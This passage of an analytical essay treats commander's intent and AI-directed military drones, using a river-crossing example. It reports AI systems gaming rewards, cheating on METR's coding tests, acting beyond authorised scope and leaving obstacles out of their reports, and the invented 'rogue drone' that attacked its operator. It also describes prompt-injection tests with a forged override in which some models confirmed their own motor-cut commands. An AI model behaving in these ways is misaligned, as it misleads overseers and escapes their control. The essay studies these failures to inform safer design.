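In April 2026, in a series of tests called HAVE HEAT, an agent flying the X-62A used live data from an infrared sensor to intercept a T-38 jet. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 intercepts in eight flights, after three months of integration and ground tests. New Atlas' *X-62A completes first fully autonomous air intercepts via live sensors* explains that live data is harder to use than the simulated feeds of earlier tests because it is often ambiguous, incomplete and noisy. The tests therefore answer part of the old objection about perfect information. But Lockheed Martin made the agent, and its account doesn't give the number of failed attempts. Flying into position to intercept one aircraft is also a narrower task than a dogfight.

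The Test Pilot School ran a second series, HAVE HOLIDAYS, in the same month. According to EIN Presswire's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*, the series included an agent from an outside developer and improved safety rules to stop autonomous aircraft from violating limits set by the user. The school plans to add a radar, more computing power and modern data links next.

Limits that the user can set improve on a penalty fixed in training, because an operator could change the number that sets a boundary, such as an altitude floor, before take-off without waiting weeks for a new policy. The agent's purpose is harder to change in this way. An agent that has learned only to intercept aircraft has no setting for protecting a column of lorries.

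## When the stated objective is met and the purpose is not

Learned pilots were very good at earning their reward, even where it left out something a human pilot would have taken for granted. When this goes wrong, AI safety researchers call it specification gaming. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, defined it as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome, and collected about 60 examples.

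In one case, the designers wanted a robot arm to put a red Lego block on top of a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm turned the red block upside down instead. In the boat-racing game Coast Runners, the designers wanted the boat to finish quickly but also gave it points for hitting green blocks along the course, so the boat went round in circles hitting the same blocks.

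Krakovna and colleagues blame the specification in such cases, since the learning algorithm did its job. A weaker algorithm might never have found the trick. A reward that is safe in one machine can therefore fail in a more capable one, so an air force that upgrades its drones' software can't assume the old reward is still good enough.

The same inventiveness can also be welcome. AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, won its second game against him with the help of a move that surprised human experts. Krakovna and colleagues put that move and the flipped block at opposite ends of one scale, and concede that they have no objective way to tell such solutions apart. A lieutenant who ignored all three crossings and found a ferry would also have done something nobody ordered, but it would count as initiative because it served the purpose. A score that leaves out the purpose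 can't be used to distinguish that kind of initiative from a solution like the flipped block.

The fault may also lie in the training environment. One simulated robot was supposed to learn to walk but instead learned to hook its legs together and slide along the ground, which the simulator's physics allowed. A simulator for the river might count a report as delivered whenever a drone transmits. Drones trained in it could learn to transmit from wherever they were, and the column would receive no reports under real jamming.

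### What the machine is trying to do

Intent alignment is about the machine's motives. *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (Christiano, 2018) calls an AI system A aligned with an operator H if "A is trying to do what H wants it to do". Christiano used the more specific name "intent alignment" for this property in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP.

The definition leaves out competence. In Christiano's example, an assistant buys apples because it thinks H likes them, but H prefers oranges. The assistant is aligned but mistaken. Similarly, the drones might leave the fallen bridge to help the column when the commander wanted them to watch for enemy engineers on the far bank. They would have guessed wrong while trying to do the right thing. A fuller order would have prevented that mistake, but it would not help with drones that stayed at the wreck to collect points.

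Christiano admits that the definition is very imprecise. It isn't clear what "trying" means for a machine, and he finds "what H wants" even more problematic. He also warns against assuming that a system's motive is whatever its training rewarded. Evolution selected humans for reproductive success, but few people set out to maximise it. So an engineer can't tell what a drone is trying to do just by reading its reward function, and even a perfect reward could produce a drone that pursues something else.

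### Where the military problem differs

A commander who leaves the purpose out of an order makes much the same mistake as a designer who leaves it out of a reward. But most work on specification gaming assumes a less hostile setting than war.

The Lego arm failed without anyone trying to make it fail, but an enemy could exploit the drones' objective deliberately. An enemy who works out that the drones earn points for keeping the north bridge in view could leave the bridge standing and mine the road beyond it. The drones would keep earning points for watching a bridge that the column couldn't safely use. Designers normally look for gaps between the objective and its purpose that a machine might find by accident during training, but here they would also need to look for gaps that an intelligent opponent could create on purpose.

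Christiano's definition refers to a single operator, but the drones answer to the commander who sent them, the column has its own commander, and both officers serve the intent of somebody above them. If the column's commander asks for an escort while the drones' commander wants them watching the crossing, the definition doesn't settle whose wishes count. Nested intent helps because the drones can choose the action that better serves the purpose both officers share, but it helps less with an ally who has a different purpose.

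A machine designed only to do what its commander wants would carry out unlawful orders as well as lawful ones, whereas soldiers have a duty to refuse plainly unlawful orders. Aligning the machine more closely with the commander's intent wouldn't solve this problem, so some limits have to hold whatever the commander wants.

Christiano's aligned assistant also decides when to check with H, based on how important the decision is, how confident the assistant is, and how annoying H would find the question. Jamming prevents drones from checking, so a misunderstanding that one question at 04:30 would have cleared up leaves four drones in the wrong place at 06:00.

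### How large a bonus would move the drones

If drones stay at a fallen bridge because watching it earns points, designers can assign more points to getting the column across, but choosing how many is harder than it looks.

Suppose the designers give the team one point for each minute it watches the north bridge, up to 06:00, and the four drones move together. The bridge collapses at 04:30. If the drones stay, they earn another 90 points, but the column has to guess which of the other two crossings is open, with a 0.5 chance of getting across in time. If they leave, they earn no more points, but they find the open crossing and raise the column's chance to 0.95. With no points for getting the column across, the drones score higher by staying.

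Now add a bonus of *B* points if the column crosses by 06:00. The expected scores are:

> staying = 90 + 0.5*B*
>
> leaving = 0.95*B*

Leaving scores higher only if 0.45*B* is more than 90, so the bonus has to exceed 200 points. A designer who had worked this out might choose 250 to leave a margin.

But suppose the drones had started their watch earlier and the bridge had fallen at 03:30. They could then earn reward for another 150 minutes of watching, so the bonus would have to exceed 150 divided by 0.45, or about 333.

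| Bridge falls at | Bonus needed | Score for staying, with a bonus of 250 | Score for leaving, with a bonus of 250 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 04:30 | More than 200 | 215 | 237.5 |
| 03:30 | More than 333 | 275 | 237.5 |

With the same bonus, the drones leave after the later collapse but stay at the wreck after the earlier one, even though they then have more time to be useful. The extra hour should improve the column's chances if the drones leave, but even if it made the crossing certain, the bonus would have to exceed 300 to make them go. On the original figures, a bonus of 250 makes the drones leave only if the bridge falls after about 04:07.

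The designers could set the bonus at 10,000, and the drones would leave in both cases. But every other term in the reward would then be small by comparison. If the penalty for flying through airspace reserved for another unit is 50 points, the drones would fly through it whenever doing so raised the column's chance of crossing by more than half a percentage point. The designers could raise that penalty too, but they would then have to reconsider it against every other term.

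While the bridge stood, each minute of watching helped the column, and one point was a tolerable measure of that help. After the bridge collapsed, further watching did nothing for the column, but the drones still earned points for it at the same rate because the weight was fixed. An officer would have reassessed the value of watching at once.

It is better to stop the payments when the bridge can no longer carry vehicles. Staying is then worth 0.5*B* and leaving 0.95*B*, so any positive bonus makes leaving the better choice. This puts the lapse condition from the task tree into the reward. It fixes this failure, but the designers have to foresee how a watch might stop being useful. If the bridge were intact but under artillery fire, for example, the payments would continue.

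A more general fix is potential-based shaping, which gives the machine points for progress and takes them back if it retreats. Krakovna and colleagues cite the circling boat as a case where the extra points were not designed this way. Even with this kind of shaping, the final reward would still have to describe what the commander wants.

### The "rogue drone" story

The best-known military example of specification gaming is a simulation that never took place. Colonel Tucker "Cinco" Hamilton, the U.S. Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, described it at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London on 23–24 May 2023. According to the society's summary of his talk, an AI-controlled drone had to find and destroy surface-to-air missile sites, with a human making the final decision on each strike. Because training had reinforced destroying the sites, the drone attacked the operator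 who was withholding permission. Its trainers then took points away for killing the operator, so it destroyed the communication tower the operator was using.

The story spread quickly online. On 2 June the society added a correction in which Hamilton said he had misspoken and the simulation was a "thought experiment" from outside the military. Tuquero's *U.S. Air Force didn’t conduct AI simulation in which military drone killed operator* (2023) rated the claim false. Air Force Times' *Air Force official’s musings on rogue drone targeting humans go viral* (2023) reported that an Air Force spokesperson denied any such simulation had taken place. Nobody seems to have established who came up with the thought experiment, and Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* (2023) found no further details of its origin.

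Hamilton said the Air Force would not need to run the experiment to know that the outcome was plausible, which seems too strong. For a drone to learn this behaviour, the simulator would have to include the operator and the tower as things the drone could destroy, and the drone would have to try destroying them during training. The score would also have to count unapproved strikes. Designers can remove that last condition by awarding points only for approved strikes, so that the drone can earn no more points after killing the operator.

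A drone rewarded for approved strikes would still gain from getting more approvals, for example by describing a doubtful target as a certain one. Krakovna and colleagues use the term reward tampering for a general form of this problem, in which a machine acting in the real world may be able to influence the people whose preferences it is supposed to satisfy. Such influence seems more realistic and harder to spot than an attack on the operator.

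The story is invented, so it is not evidence of how military drones behave, but it does illustrate the weakness of penalising bad actions one at a time. When the drone lost points for killing its operator, it could still avoid a veto by destroying the communications tower.

### General AI agents in 2026

Evidence of this comes from general-purpose AI agents, which mostly write software and use computers. In June 2026, METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its suite of software tasks (METR, 2026). The suite has over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. METR usually reports a "50% time horizon", which is how long people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time.

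METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had evaluated with the same agent software. It counts as cheating any attempt to score better by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The estimate depended almost entirely on what the evaluators did with such attempts:

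| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. The highest is more than twenty times the lowest, although all three come from the same set of attempts. An army that scored a drone only by whether it met its stated objective could make the same kind of error and would have no reason to suspect it.

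METR thinks that the prompts and the exact wording of the tasks also influence how often a model cheats, so the cheating shouldn't be attributed entirely to the model's character. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, though METR reports that the review didn't change its conclusions.

METR found it somewhat reassuring that the misbehaviour was so easy to see, since this suggests that OpenAI would also notice something worse. METR would worry more about a later model that misbehaved much less, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. A commander therefore can't tell whether a fall in observed violations reflects better behaviour unless somebody has checked that the monitoring still works.

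OpenAI had a different problem with a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October 2026. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* summarizes a Wall Street Journal report of 28 September that the company was dropping the release. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Journal that the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and worse at what OpenAI calls "scope authorization". It would go ahead without asking permission, and sometimes tried to use outside tools and services when this might be unsafe.

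Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, which carries the Journal's report, quotes Jain on the difficulty of keeping a model within its scope while "avoiding laziness" on difficult tasks. The model had improved on laziness. Armies face a similar trade-off when they ask for disciplined initiative. A drone with too little initiative keeps filming the wreckage until 06:00, and one with too much takes the quickest route to the ford through another unit's airspace. Jain's account suggests that developers can improve either persistence or adherence to scope while the other gets worse, although OpenAI hasn't shown that improving persistence caused the scope violations.

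OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). The new model did about as well as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work, according to a passage of OpenAI's safety report quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers this under the heading "Blocker Deception". A drone with the same tendency might report that the ford is usable and omit the deep stretch it couldn't inspect, and the column's commander would have no way of knowing that anything was missing.

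OpenAI has also changed its procedures. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a requirement for safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use) and for stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. The company trains its frontier models without live internet access, and monitors them in most settings, because it can't yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm. When a drone's link is jammed, it has to use its own judgement and can't be monitored from outside.

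None of these agents was flying a drone, so we can infer little about military software from how often they cheat or exceed their scope. But these models follow complicated instructions in ordinary English, and their developers still find them breaking rules. This suggests that specification gaming isn't limited to simple game-playing programs and won't disappear just because machines can read instructions.

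### Learning the reward from people

Designers can have the machine infer the reward from human feedback instead of writing it themselves. Krakovna and colleagues point out that it's often easier to judge whether an outcome has been achieved than to specify it. Lockheed's advisers had the same advantage when they spotted mistakes in playbacks of dogfights.

One method asks people to compare two short clips of behaviour. The software gives each clip a score and predicts the person's choice from the difference:

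> probability of preferring A = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If clip A scores 2 more than clip B, the predicted chance that the person prefers A is 88%. Training adjusts the scoring rule until its predictions fit the choices people made, and the machine then learns to maximise the score. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano et al., 2017) used this method to teach a simulated robot to do backflips, from about 900 comparisons that took less than an hour of a person's time. In the river example, an officer could compare a clip of drones circling the wreck with one of them leaving for the ford, without having to decide whether the bonus should be 200 points or 333.

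One of the best-known objections comes from the same work. A simulated hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned to hover between the object and the camera, so that it appeared to the human evaluator to have succeeded. An officer watching a drone over the ford might similarly approve an inspection that missed the deepest part of the river. More feedback can correct such mistakes once somebody notices them.

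Learning from demonstrations, or inverse reinforcement learning, starts with people doing the task. The software then looks for a reward function under which their actions would make sense, but many rewards usually fit the same actions. This is a serious problem at the river because, while the north bridge stands, a team that cares only about watching it behaves the same way as a team that cares about the column. If the software starts by giving these two explanations equal odds, the odds will still be equal after a hundred demonstrations with the bridge intact.

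One demonstration with the bridge down would be more informative than all of those. Suppose an officer is 90% likely to send the drones to look for another crossing if the column matters, and 10% likely if the watch does. If the officer sends them, the probability that the column matters rises from 50% to 90%. Armies that want to teach machines by example should therefore record exercises in which the plan fails, even though officers are probably least proud of these.

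With both methods, the machine still maximises an approximation of what people want. *Defining and characterizing reward gaming* (2022) warns that this can be dangerous, because a learned reward may overlook side effects or encourage a system to seek power. The officer's comparisons might never include a drone that flies low over a village on the way to the ford, so the learned score could fail to penalise that route.

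*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2017) deals with the uncertainty more directly. Its method treats the written reward as evidence of what the designer wanted, assuming the designer chose a reward that worked in the training situations. In the paper's example, a designer writes a reward for a simulated robot that will cross grass and dirt, and the robot then encounters lava. A robot that follows the reward literally may drive straight through. Under the new method, the reward leaves it uncertain whether lava is harmless, so the robot plans cautiously and tends to go round.

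This fits the river example well in one respect. A reward of one point a minute would have worked in every training mission with an intact bridge, whether the watch served only the column or had some further use. The software should therefore treat both purposes as possible when the bridge falls. Let *q* be the probability that the watch has a separate value equal to that of a successful crossing. Staying is then worth 0.5 + *q* and leaving 0.95, so the drones should leave if *q* is below 0.45. This comparison doesn't count points per minute, so an earlier collapse doesn't make the drones more likely to stay.

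The caution that saved the robot from the lava is less useful here. The robot could go around the lava on familiar ground, but the drones have no familiar option because no training mission included a wrecked bridge. The calculation also needs a value for *q*, which missions with an intact bridge can't provide. The commander could supply it by writing that the drones are watching the bridge only for the sake of the column, but a reward function can't include a written explanation.

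## Giving intent in plain language to language-model agents

A language model can read a written explanation of why the drones are keeping watch, and can probably work out from it what should happen when the bridge falls. But it outputs only text, so other software has to use that text to fly the drones. A language-model agent is a model connected to such software and to some form of memory, so that it can plan and act over many steps.

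COA-GPT, an early military example that Vinicius Goecks and Nicholas Waytowich presented in 2024, only drafted plans, or courses of action (COAs). They gave a general-purpose language model a description of the mission and some military doctrine. Within seconds it produced a draft, which a commander could correct in ordinary English. Goecks and Waytowich, who had earlier worked on the "artificial commander" for *StarCraft II*, tested COA-GPT in a version of that game, not on real vehicles.

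### From a sentence to a flight

Ramos Silva and Burke (2026), in *An LLM-Agnostic, MAVLink-Based Drone Command and Control Interface and Agentic Harness*, describe a system that does fly them. Their program, DroneServer, connects language models from different companies to ArduPilot and PX4, the two main open-source autopilots. Applied to the river crossing, the process would go like this:

1. Reading the order. A program on the ground sends the model the commander's text and a description of every function it may use. DroneServer has 98 functions, such as taking off or flying to a coordinate. The descriptions take up about 22,000 tokens (the fragments of words in which language models process text).
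2. Planning. The model works out that the column needs another crossing and that the drones should inspect the centre bridge and the ford.
3. Calling a function. The model replies with a request, such as to fly drone 1 to the ford at a height of 60 metres. The ground program passes this to the server, which checks it and sends it to the drone.
4. Observing. The drone's position, its battery level or a refusal from the server goes back to the model as text.
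5. Replanning. The model chooses the next function in the light of the result, and the cycle repeats until it declares the mission complete.

Many systems leave out the last two steps. Ramos Silva and Burke surveyed 22 earlier systems that combined language models with drones. In 12 of them, the model produces a program or mission file once and is not used again. Such a system may translate an order well, but nothing in it would connect the collapse with the column's route.

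### What the autopilot and the checks still do

The model makes decisions on a scale of seconds, while the autopilot steadies the aircraft hundreds of times a second. If the link fails, the autopilot circles or flies home without input from the model. The server also sends the drone home when the battery falls to 25% and lands it at 10%.

Every function call first passes through fixed checks on altitude, speed and the permitted zone. Dangerous calls, such as cutting the motors, need a second, confirming call. The checks took a median of 0.12 milliseconds in simulation. The round trip for a function call took a median of 211 milliseconds with ArduPilot and 377 with PX4, not counting the model's computing time. These delays would be too long for a dogfight but hardly matter for a choice between two crossings.

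The designers also added a wait function because the model was poor at judging how long actions take. Without one, a model would issue the commands for take-off and forward flight in immediate succession and fly the drone into the ground.

### How reliably models fly from plain English

Ramos Silva and Burke wrote ten missions, each a short paragraph of ordinary English. In one, the drone had to fly a square with 60-metre sides and confirm that it had reached each corner before moving on. As a baseline, a script with no language model flew the missions by calling the same functions in a fixed order, which showed that the equipment could carry them out.

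In simulation, eight of the eleven models completed 90% to 100% of the six flying missions. The researchers then flew real quadcopters in a netted cage, with a human safety pilot ready to take over. Models from five providers each flew a new mission on two aircraft, and all ten flights succeeded. The researchers treat these flights as demonstrations and do not calculate a success rate from them.

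The models did much worse on longer missions. The script completed a 37.8-minute survey, but six of nine scored trials failed when models supervised the same mission. Ramos Silva and Burke attributed failures on multi-step missions partly to their own software. Its status messages seemed to describe the whole mission when the server was tracking only the current leg, and the models interpreted them that way. At the river, an agent might read "survey complete" after one crossing has been surveyed and never send a drone to the other.

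Most of these missions specified exactly what to do, so the scores mainly measure how well models carry out clear instructions. The mission closest to an intent was a request to fly to the nearest hospital. The model had to search a map service and choose a destination, but the order still included an instruction to look for a closer hospital if the server refused the first.

### Where the model is when the link fails

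DroneServer's models run on computers on the ground or in a company's data centre. If jamming cuts off the drones at 04:30, they also lose contact with the model that could have worked out what to do. A long mission can continue through an interruption because the autopilot has the waypoints on board, but no model revises them in flight. The drones would therefore keep watching the fallen bridge, even if the model had interpreted the order correctly.

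Engineers could put a smaller model on the drone. One onboard design that Ramos Silva and Burke cite runs a model with 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) at 5 to 6 tokens a second and draws up to 220 watts. It would take about a minute to write a plan of 300 tokens, which is acceptable with 90 minutes left. But running the model onboard would shorten flights, and the smaller model would reason less well while in charge at a time when nobody could correct it.

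### Smaller models in simulated teams

Two other studies used models of roughly that size to direct teams of vehicles. *CommandSwarm* (Majeed and Majid, 2026) tested eleven open models with 6.7 to 14 billion parameters, compressed to run on modest hardware. The system first translates spoken or written commands and filters out unsafe ones. The model then writes a behaviour tree, a set of branching instructions for which action a robot takes under which conditions. Finally, a conventional program rejects any tree containing an action that isn't on an approved list. Majeed and Majid conclude that compact models can produce useful trees if the system checks them this way.

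In *Tactical Decision for Multi-UGV Confrontation with a Vision-Language Model-Based Commander*, Wang, Wu and Chen (2025) simulated battles between two equal teams of ground vehicles. A model with 7 billion parameters turned an overhead image into a written description of the battlefield. A second model, with 3 billion parameters, used the description to give each vehicle a waypoint and an action, such as attacking, supporting or luring. The researchers report a win rate of over 80% against their baseline models.

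The system's artificial commander never receives a human commander's intent. Its priorities come from training on decisions made by a set of rules, one of which makes a lone survivor retreat when it faces several enemies. That rule is sensible for winning the skirmish, but if the last vehicle had to hold a road for five more minutes while a convoy escaped, the human commander would have no way to explain this to the system, even though both halves of it use words.

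### The Army's aim and the orchestrator prize

In October 2025 Brigadier General Travis McIntosh of the 101st Airborne Division said that AI autonomy would become useful "when your drones can understand commander's intent". He complained that a drone ambush took four soldiers, one each to fly the drone, provide security, carry equipment and set up antennas, according to Defense One's *The Army wants drones that understand ‘commander’s intent’* (2025). On the same panel Major General Clair Gill, the Army's top aviator, said that soldiers could already use language models to tell a drone what to do, and that the algorithms then executed it "in a very disciplined fashion". Gill was describing a drone that follows instructions reliably. If McIntosh meant "intent" in its doctrinal sense, his drone would also have to recognise when to depart from its instructions.

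On 13 January 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) launched a competition with prizes of up to $100 million for an Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator, software to let one person direct many kinds of uncrewed vehicle. Companies had to complete each round of tests to reach the next. Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who led the military group behind the project, wanted people to command the vehicles through "plain language that expresses desired effects, constraints, timing, and priorities" (quoted in DIU, 2026).

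Donovan's list covers much of what a good intent contains, but neither the list nor the sample orders mention the reason for the operation. The orders include putting five craft into formation, and holding position to save battery unless a threat crosses a certain line, according to Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm ‘orchestrator’* (2026). The second order covers one foreseen event and gives the vehicles no guidance for any other.

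The guidance to bidders requires the software to work when communications are intermittent and to show operators a realistic picture of the connection, "preventing false assumptions of control". At the river, a display that still listed the four drones as available at 04:31 could make the commander think a new order had reached them.

The organisers of the Pentagon's drone swarm competition did not publish a list of entrants. Applied Intuition, Sierra Nevada Corporation and Noda AI submitted one of the successful bids together, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI voice technology picked for Pentagon's drone swarm competition* (2026). Their bid included an open-source OpenAI model, which people familiar with the matter said would only translate voice commands into digital instructions. SpaceX and xAI also entered and were reportedly working together on the entire project, according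 to The Decoder's *Musk's companies join Pentagon competition for voice-controlled autonomous drone swarms*. Several defence officials wanted to limit generative AI to translation and keep it from controlling the drones' behaviour.

That limit is much easier to apply to an order to form a line than to "get the column across by 06:00", because translating the second order into instructions means deciding which crossings to inspect and which drones to risk. The closer an order is to a statement of intent, the more of the commander's decisions the translator makes.

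The competition was supposed to last six months. On 19 November 2026, ten months after the launch, the Pentagon announced that the programme had advanced but named no winners. It will publish the results when the challenge ends, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026). Evaluators ran live tests and considered whether each entry reduced the operator's workload and could integrate different vehicles, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW’s Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Moves Ahead*. A system could do well on both by executing explicit orders efficiently, so even the full results might provide little evidence of whether it can act on a purpose.

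### What Scout AI demonstrated

In February 2026 the American start-up Scout AI released a video of its orchestrator, Fury, directing a ground vehicle and several drones in central California. According to Jacobs in *AI agents push battlefield autonomy closer to reality in military tests*, someone entered a command, the vehicle drove to a waypoint and launched the drones, and one of them hit an unarmed truck and detonated an explosive charge. The demonstration is evidence that language-model agents have coordinated real vehicles through a complete strike at least once.

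How much the software decided is harder to establish, because the details come from the company. Scout AI (2026) states that nobody scripted the mission or drove the vehicles by hand. It says Fury drew up a plan, obtained the commander's approval, and redirected the other vehicles when one drone identified the target. Fury sent commands in each vehicle's own format and left the flight controllers unmodified. Jacobs reports that a model with more than 100 billion parameters did the planning, while models with around 10 billion ran on the vehicles. That arrangement could suit the river crossing if the large model gave the smaller ones the purpose along with their tasks.

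Scout AI also claims that Fury works with degraded communications and scales "across all domains". One mission with land and air vehicles can't establish that, and the company doesn't report the number of attempts, the failure rate or a comparison with a conventional planner. Finding the target was expected, so the mission also didn't test Fury's handling of intent. That would have required a surprise, such as the truck turning out to be an ambulance.

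Scout AI describes a human "in the loop for supervision", but Jacobs writes that the system carried out the strike without real-time human intervention. Both could be true if the commander approved the plan and then only watched. The company expected to need at least another year of development before deployment. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, told reporters that the military needs such experiments but that it is hard to verify that the models behave reliably.

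### What plain language adds

The main advantage of plain language over a formal language is that the commander can mention things the formal language has no field or symbol for. For example, a commander can say "The far bank may be mined, so look for disturbed earth near the ford" without anyone adding a new entry to a standard. The agent can also combine functions in ways their designers didn't list, as in the hospital mission, which joined a map search to a flight.

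Commanders can state their intent in any words, but the agents can act only through a limited set of actions. DroneServer's models can call 98 functions, and CommandSwarm's can choose from a list of approved actions. An agent that correctly determines it should look for disturbed earth still needs a camera function that can detect it.

A goal is much easier to change in plain language than in a reward function. Lockheed's dogfighting policies took up to a month to train. By contrast, if the column's destination changes at 04:10, the commander can send a language-model agent one sentence, and it can begin replanning with its next function call. The commander can send the change only while the link is up, but can include what to do after the link drops, just as the improved intent covers a late column.

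### Wording and plausible misreadings

The same flexibility lets an agent fill a gap in an order without anyone noticing. Strachan, in *Team Players*, warns that language models tend to make assumptions and that small differences in phrasing could change what a machine does, but gives no measurements. Ramos Silva and Burke encountered a case while writing their own code. Drone software measures altitude from sea level, from the launch point, or downwards from a reference point. Their code mixed these up five times, turning "20 metres above home" into a command to fly underground.

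The improved intent for the river crossing has the same problem, because it forbids the drones to fly above 120 metres with no reference point for that height. Suppose the river is 90 metres above sea level and the drones take off from a hill 60 metres higher. If the limit is measured from sea level, the drones already exceed it on the ground. If it is measured from the launch point, they may fly 180 metres above the river, where they could meet the aircraft the limit was supposed to keep them away from. Both readings are reasonable, and an officer would probably ask which was meant, but a model may simply choose one.

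A formal notation would have forced somebody to specify the reference point, which is another reason to use one for hard limits.

### Hostile text

A language model receives both its orders and its information as text, so an enemy may be able to hide its own orders in that information. Security researchers call this prompt injection. The hostile text could arrive in a forged message or in a reply from an outside map service.

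Ramos Silva and Burke tested this with a forged emergency override. It supplied a fake authorisation code and told the models to cut the motors, climb to 5,000 metres and erase the flight logs. The server rejected the fake code and the climb every time. In 110 other trials, the order was to fly 50 kilometres away, and no aircraft left the permitted zone.

The confirmation step for dangerous commands was less effective. When a model asked to cut the motors, the server replied with a warning about the consequences and a valid confirmation code. Some models that kept trying sent the code back, and the simulated motors stopped. This happened with a model of 235 billion parameters and with one of 4 billion, so using a larger model isn't an obvious remedy. Confirmation can catch an accidental command, but it can't stop an agent that is able to confirm its own request.

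The standard connection between models and tools provides little protection by itself. In another experiment that Ramos Silva and Burke cite, its format checks rejected none of 138 attempts by models to exceed their permitted capabilities and only 1% of prompt-injection attempts. A stricter layer that specified what each device could do, and within what range, rejected all the attempts to exceed permitted capabilities and 78% of the prompt injections. The devices were small controllers, not aircraft, but the result also supports fixed limits that no wording can change.

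### Having the agent restate the order

Fury's request for the commander's approval is a simple back brief, but a plan shows only what the agent will do if everything goes as expected.

A more useful restatement includes what the agent inferred and what it had to assume. For the river crossing, it might be:

> The purpose is to get the relief column across the river by 06:00. The north bridge matters only as the column's planned route. If the bridge becomes unusable, two drones will inspect the other crossings and one will fly to the column. They will do this without permission if the link is down. This plan assumes that the 120-metre limit means height above the ground. It is unclear whether one drone should stay at the north bridge.

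The commander can correct any of this in a minute. The last two parts are probably the most valuable, because a model can paraphrase almost any order fluently, and that fluency may hide the gaps. The commander should also send approval through a channel that the agent can't use. Otherwise, the agent might approve its own plan, as the tested models confirmed their own requests. Once the commander has settled what 120 metres means, operators should load that number into the server's checks, so that the limit no longer depends on how the model interprets the sentence.

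The rest of the restatement is harder to enforce. Donovan wanted the human always to understand clearly what the system is doing and why. An agent can give a reason for anything it does, but that reason is also generated text and may not describe how the action was produced. An agent could therefore say before take-off that it will leave a fallen bridge and still be there at 04:30. Keeping the approved restatement in the model's input throughout the flight should make this less likely, but doesn't guarantee that the agent will follow it.

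## Supplying the context that orders leave out

An agent can restate an order correctly and still lack most of the background knowledge a competent scout would use to carry it out. In the order for the river crossing, commanders don't mention that loaded lorries are heavy, or that a column on a narrow road takes time to turn round, because soldiers already know such things.

### Explicit and implicit intent

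The Canadian defence scientists Ross Pigeau and Carol McCann gave an influential account of this tacit context. In *The Operational Art* (2006), they define intent as an aim or purpose "with all of its associated connotations" and divide it into two parts. Explicit intent is the stated objective and any explanation the commander adds. Implicit intent is what the commander leaves unsaid to save time, assuming that subordinates understand it anyway. It limits what they do when something unexpected happens, but doesn't tell them what to do.

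According to Stewart, Pigeau and McCann compare intent to an iceberg, with the explicit part above the waterline. The hidden part has a personal layer of individual experience, a military layer of doctrine and tradition, and a cultural layer of social norms and moral values. Pigeau and McCann think the deeper layers have more influence. In a chapter of *Command Intent* (2008), edited by Stouffer and Farley, their colleagues Bryant, Blais and Baranski say they see no evidence for such an orderly ranking. They also find the layers hard to separate because armies are products of a culture.

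In the same book, Colonel Bernd Horn describes what a short order can achieve when soldiers understand its purpose. In August 1994 the Canadian commander of a UN force in Rwanda heard reports of mass killings in one region. He sent a platoon of fewer than 40 soldiers to check the reports and to reassure the population with their presence. The platoon patrolled so constantly that local leaders thought one or two companies had arrived, and villagers who had fled began to return. In Horn's account, the order was simple, and the soldiers themselves came up with the plan to hide how few they were.

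Workers in an industrial dispute can obstruct a business by doing exactly what their written duties require and nothing else, as Pigeau and McCann point out in *Re-conceptualizing Command and Control*. Working to rule causes harm because the rules don't contain everything the business needs.

Explicit intent can also be lost as orders are passed down. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Horn gave his company commanders detailed orders. Months later he discovered that one platoon commander had passed them on as three lines: nobody knew what was happening, be ready to move, and expect security tasks anywhere. A machine that stores the commander's full text avoids this loss, but it starts with much less of the implicit intent than a human subordinate does.

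A commander can make up for missing implicit intent by stating more, but this can take an enormous amount of work. Pigeau and McCann argue that subordinates who don't share even the basic principles must also be told what not to do, and there are far more unacceptable solutions than acceptable ones. A commander could never list everything the drones shouldn't do at the river.

People are supposed to acquire implicit intent by working together. Peder Beausang asked 12 Canadian and 12 Swedish senior commanders to graph how much effort they had put into making their intent clear during a year-long operation. Most drew a line that stayed high for the first four to six months and then fell steeply. Pigeau and McCann suggest that the commanders had become confident that subordinates understood them. That confidence may have been misplaced, because in a U.S. Army experiment summarised by Holder,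 how long commanders and subordinates had worked together made no significant difference to how well the subordinates' decisions matched the commander's intent.

### An hour with a folded card

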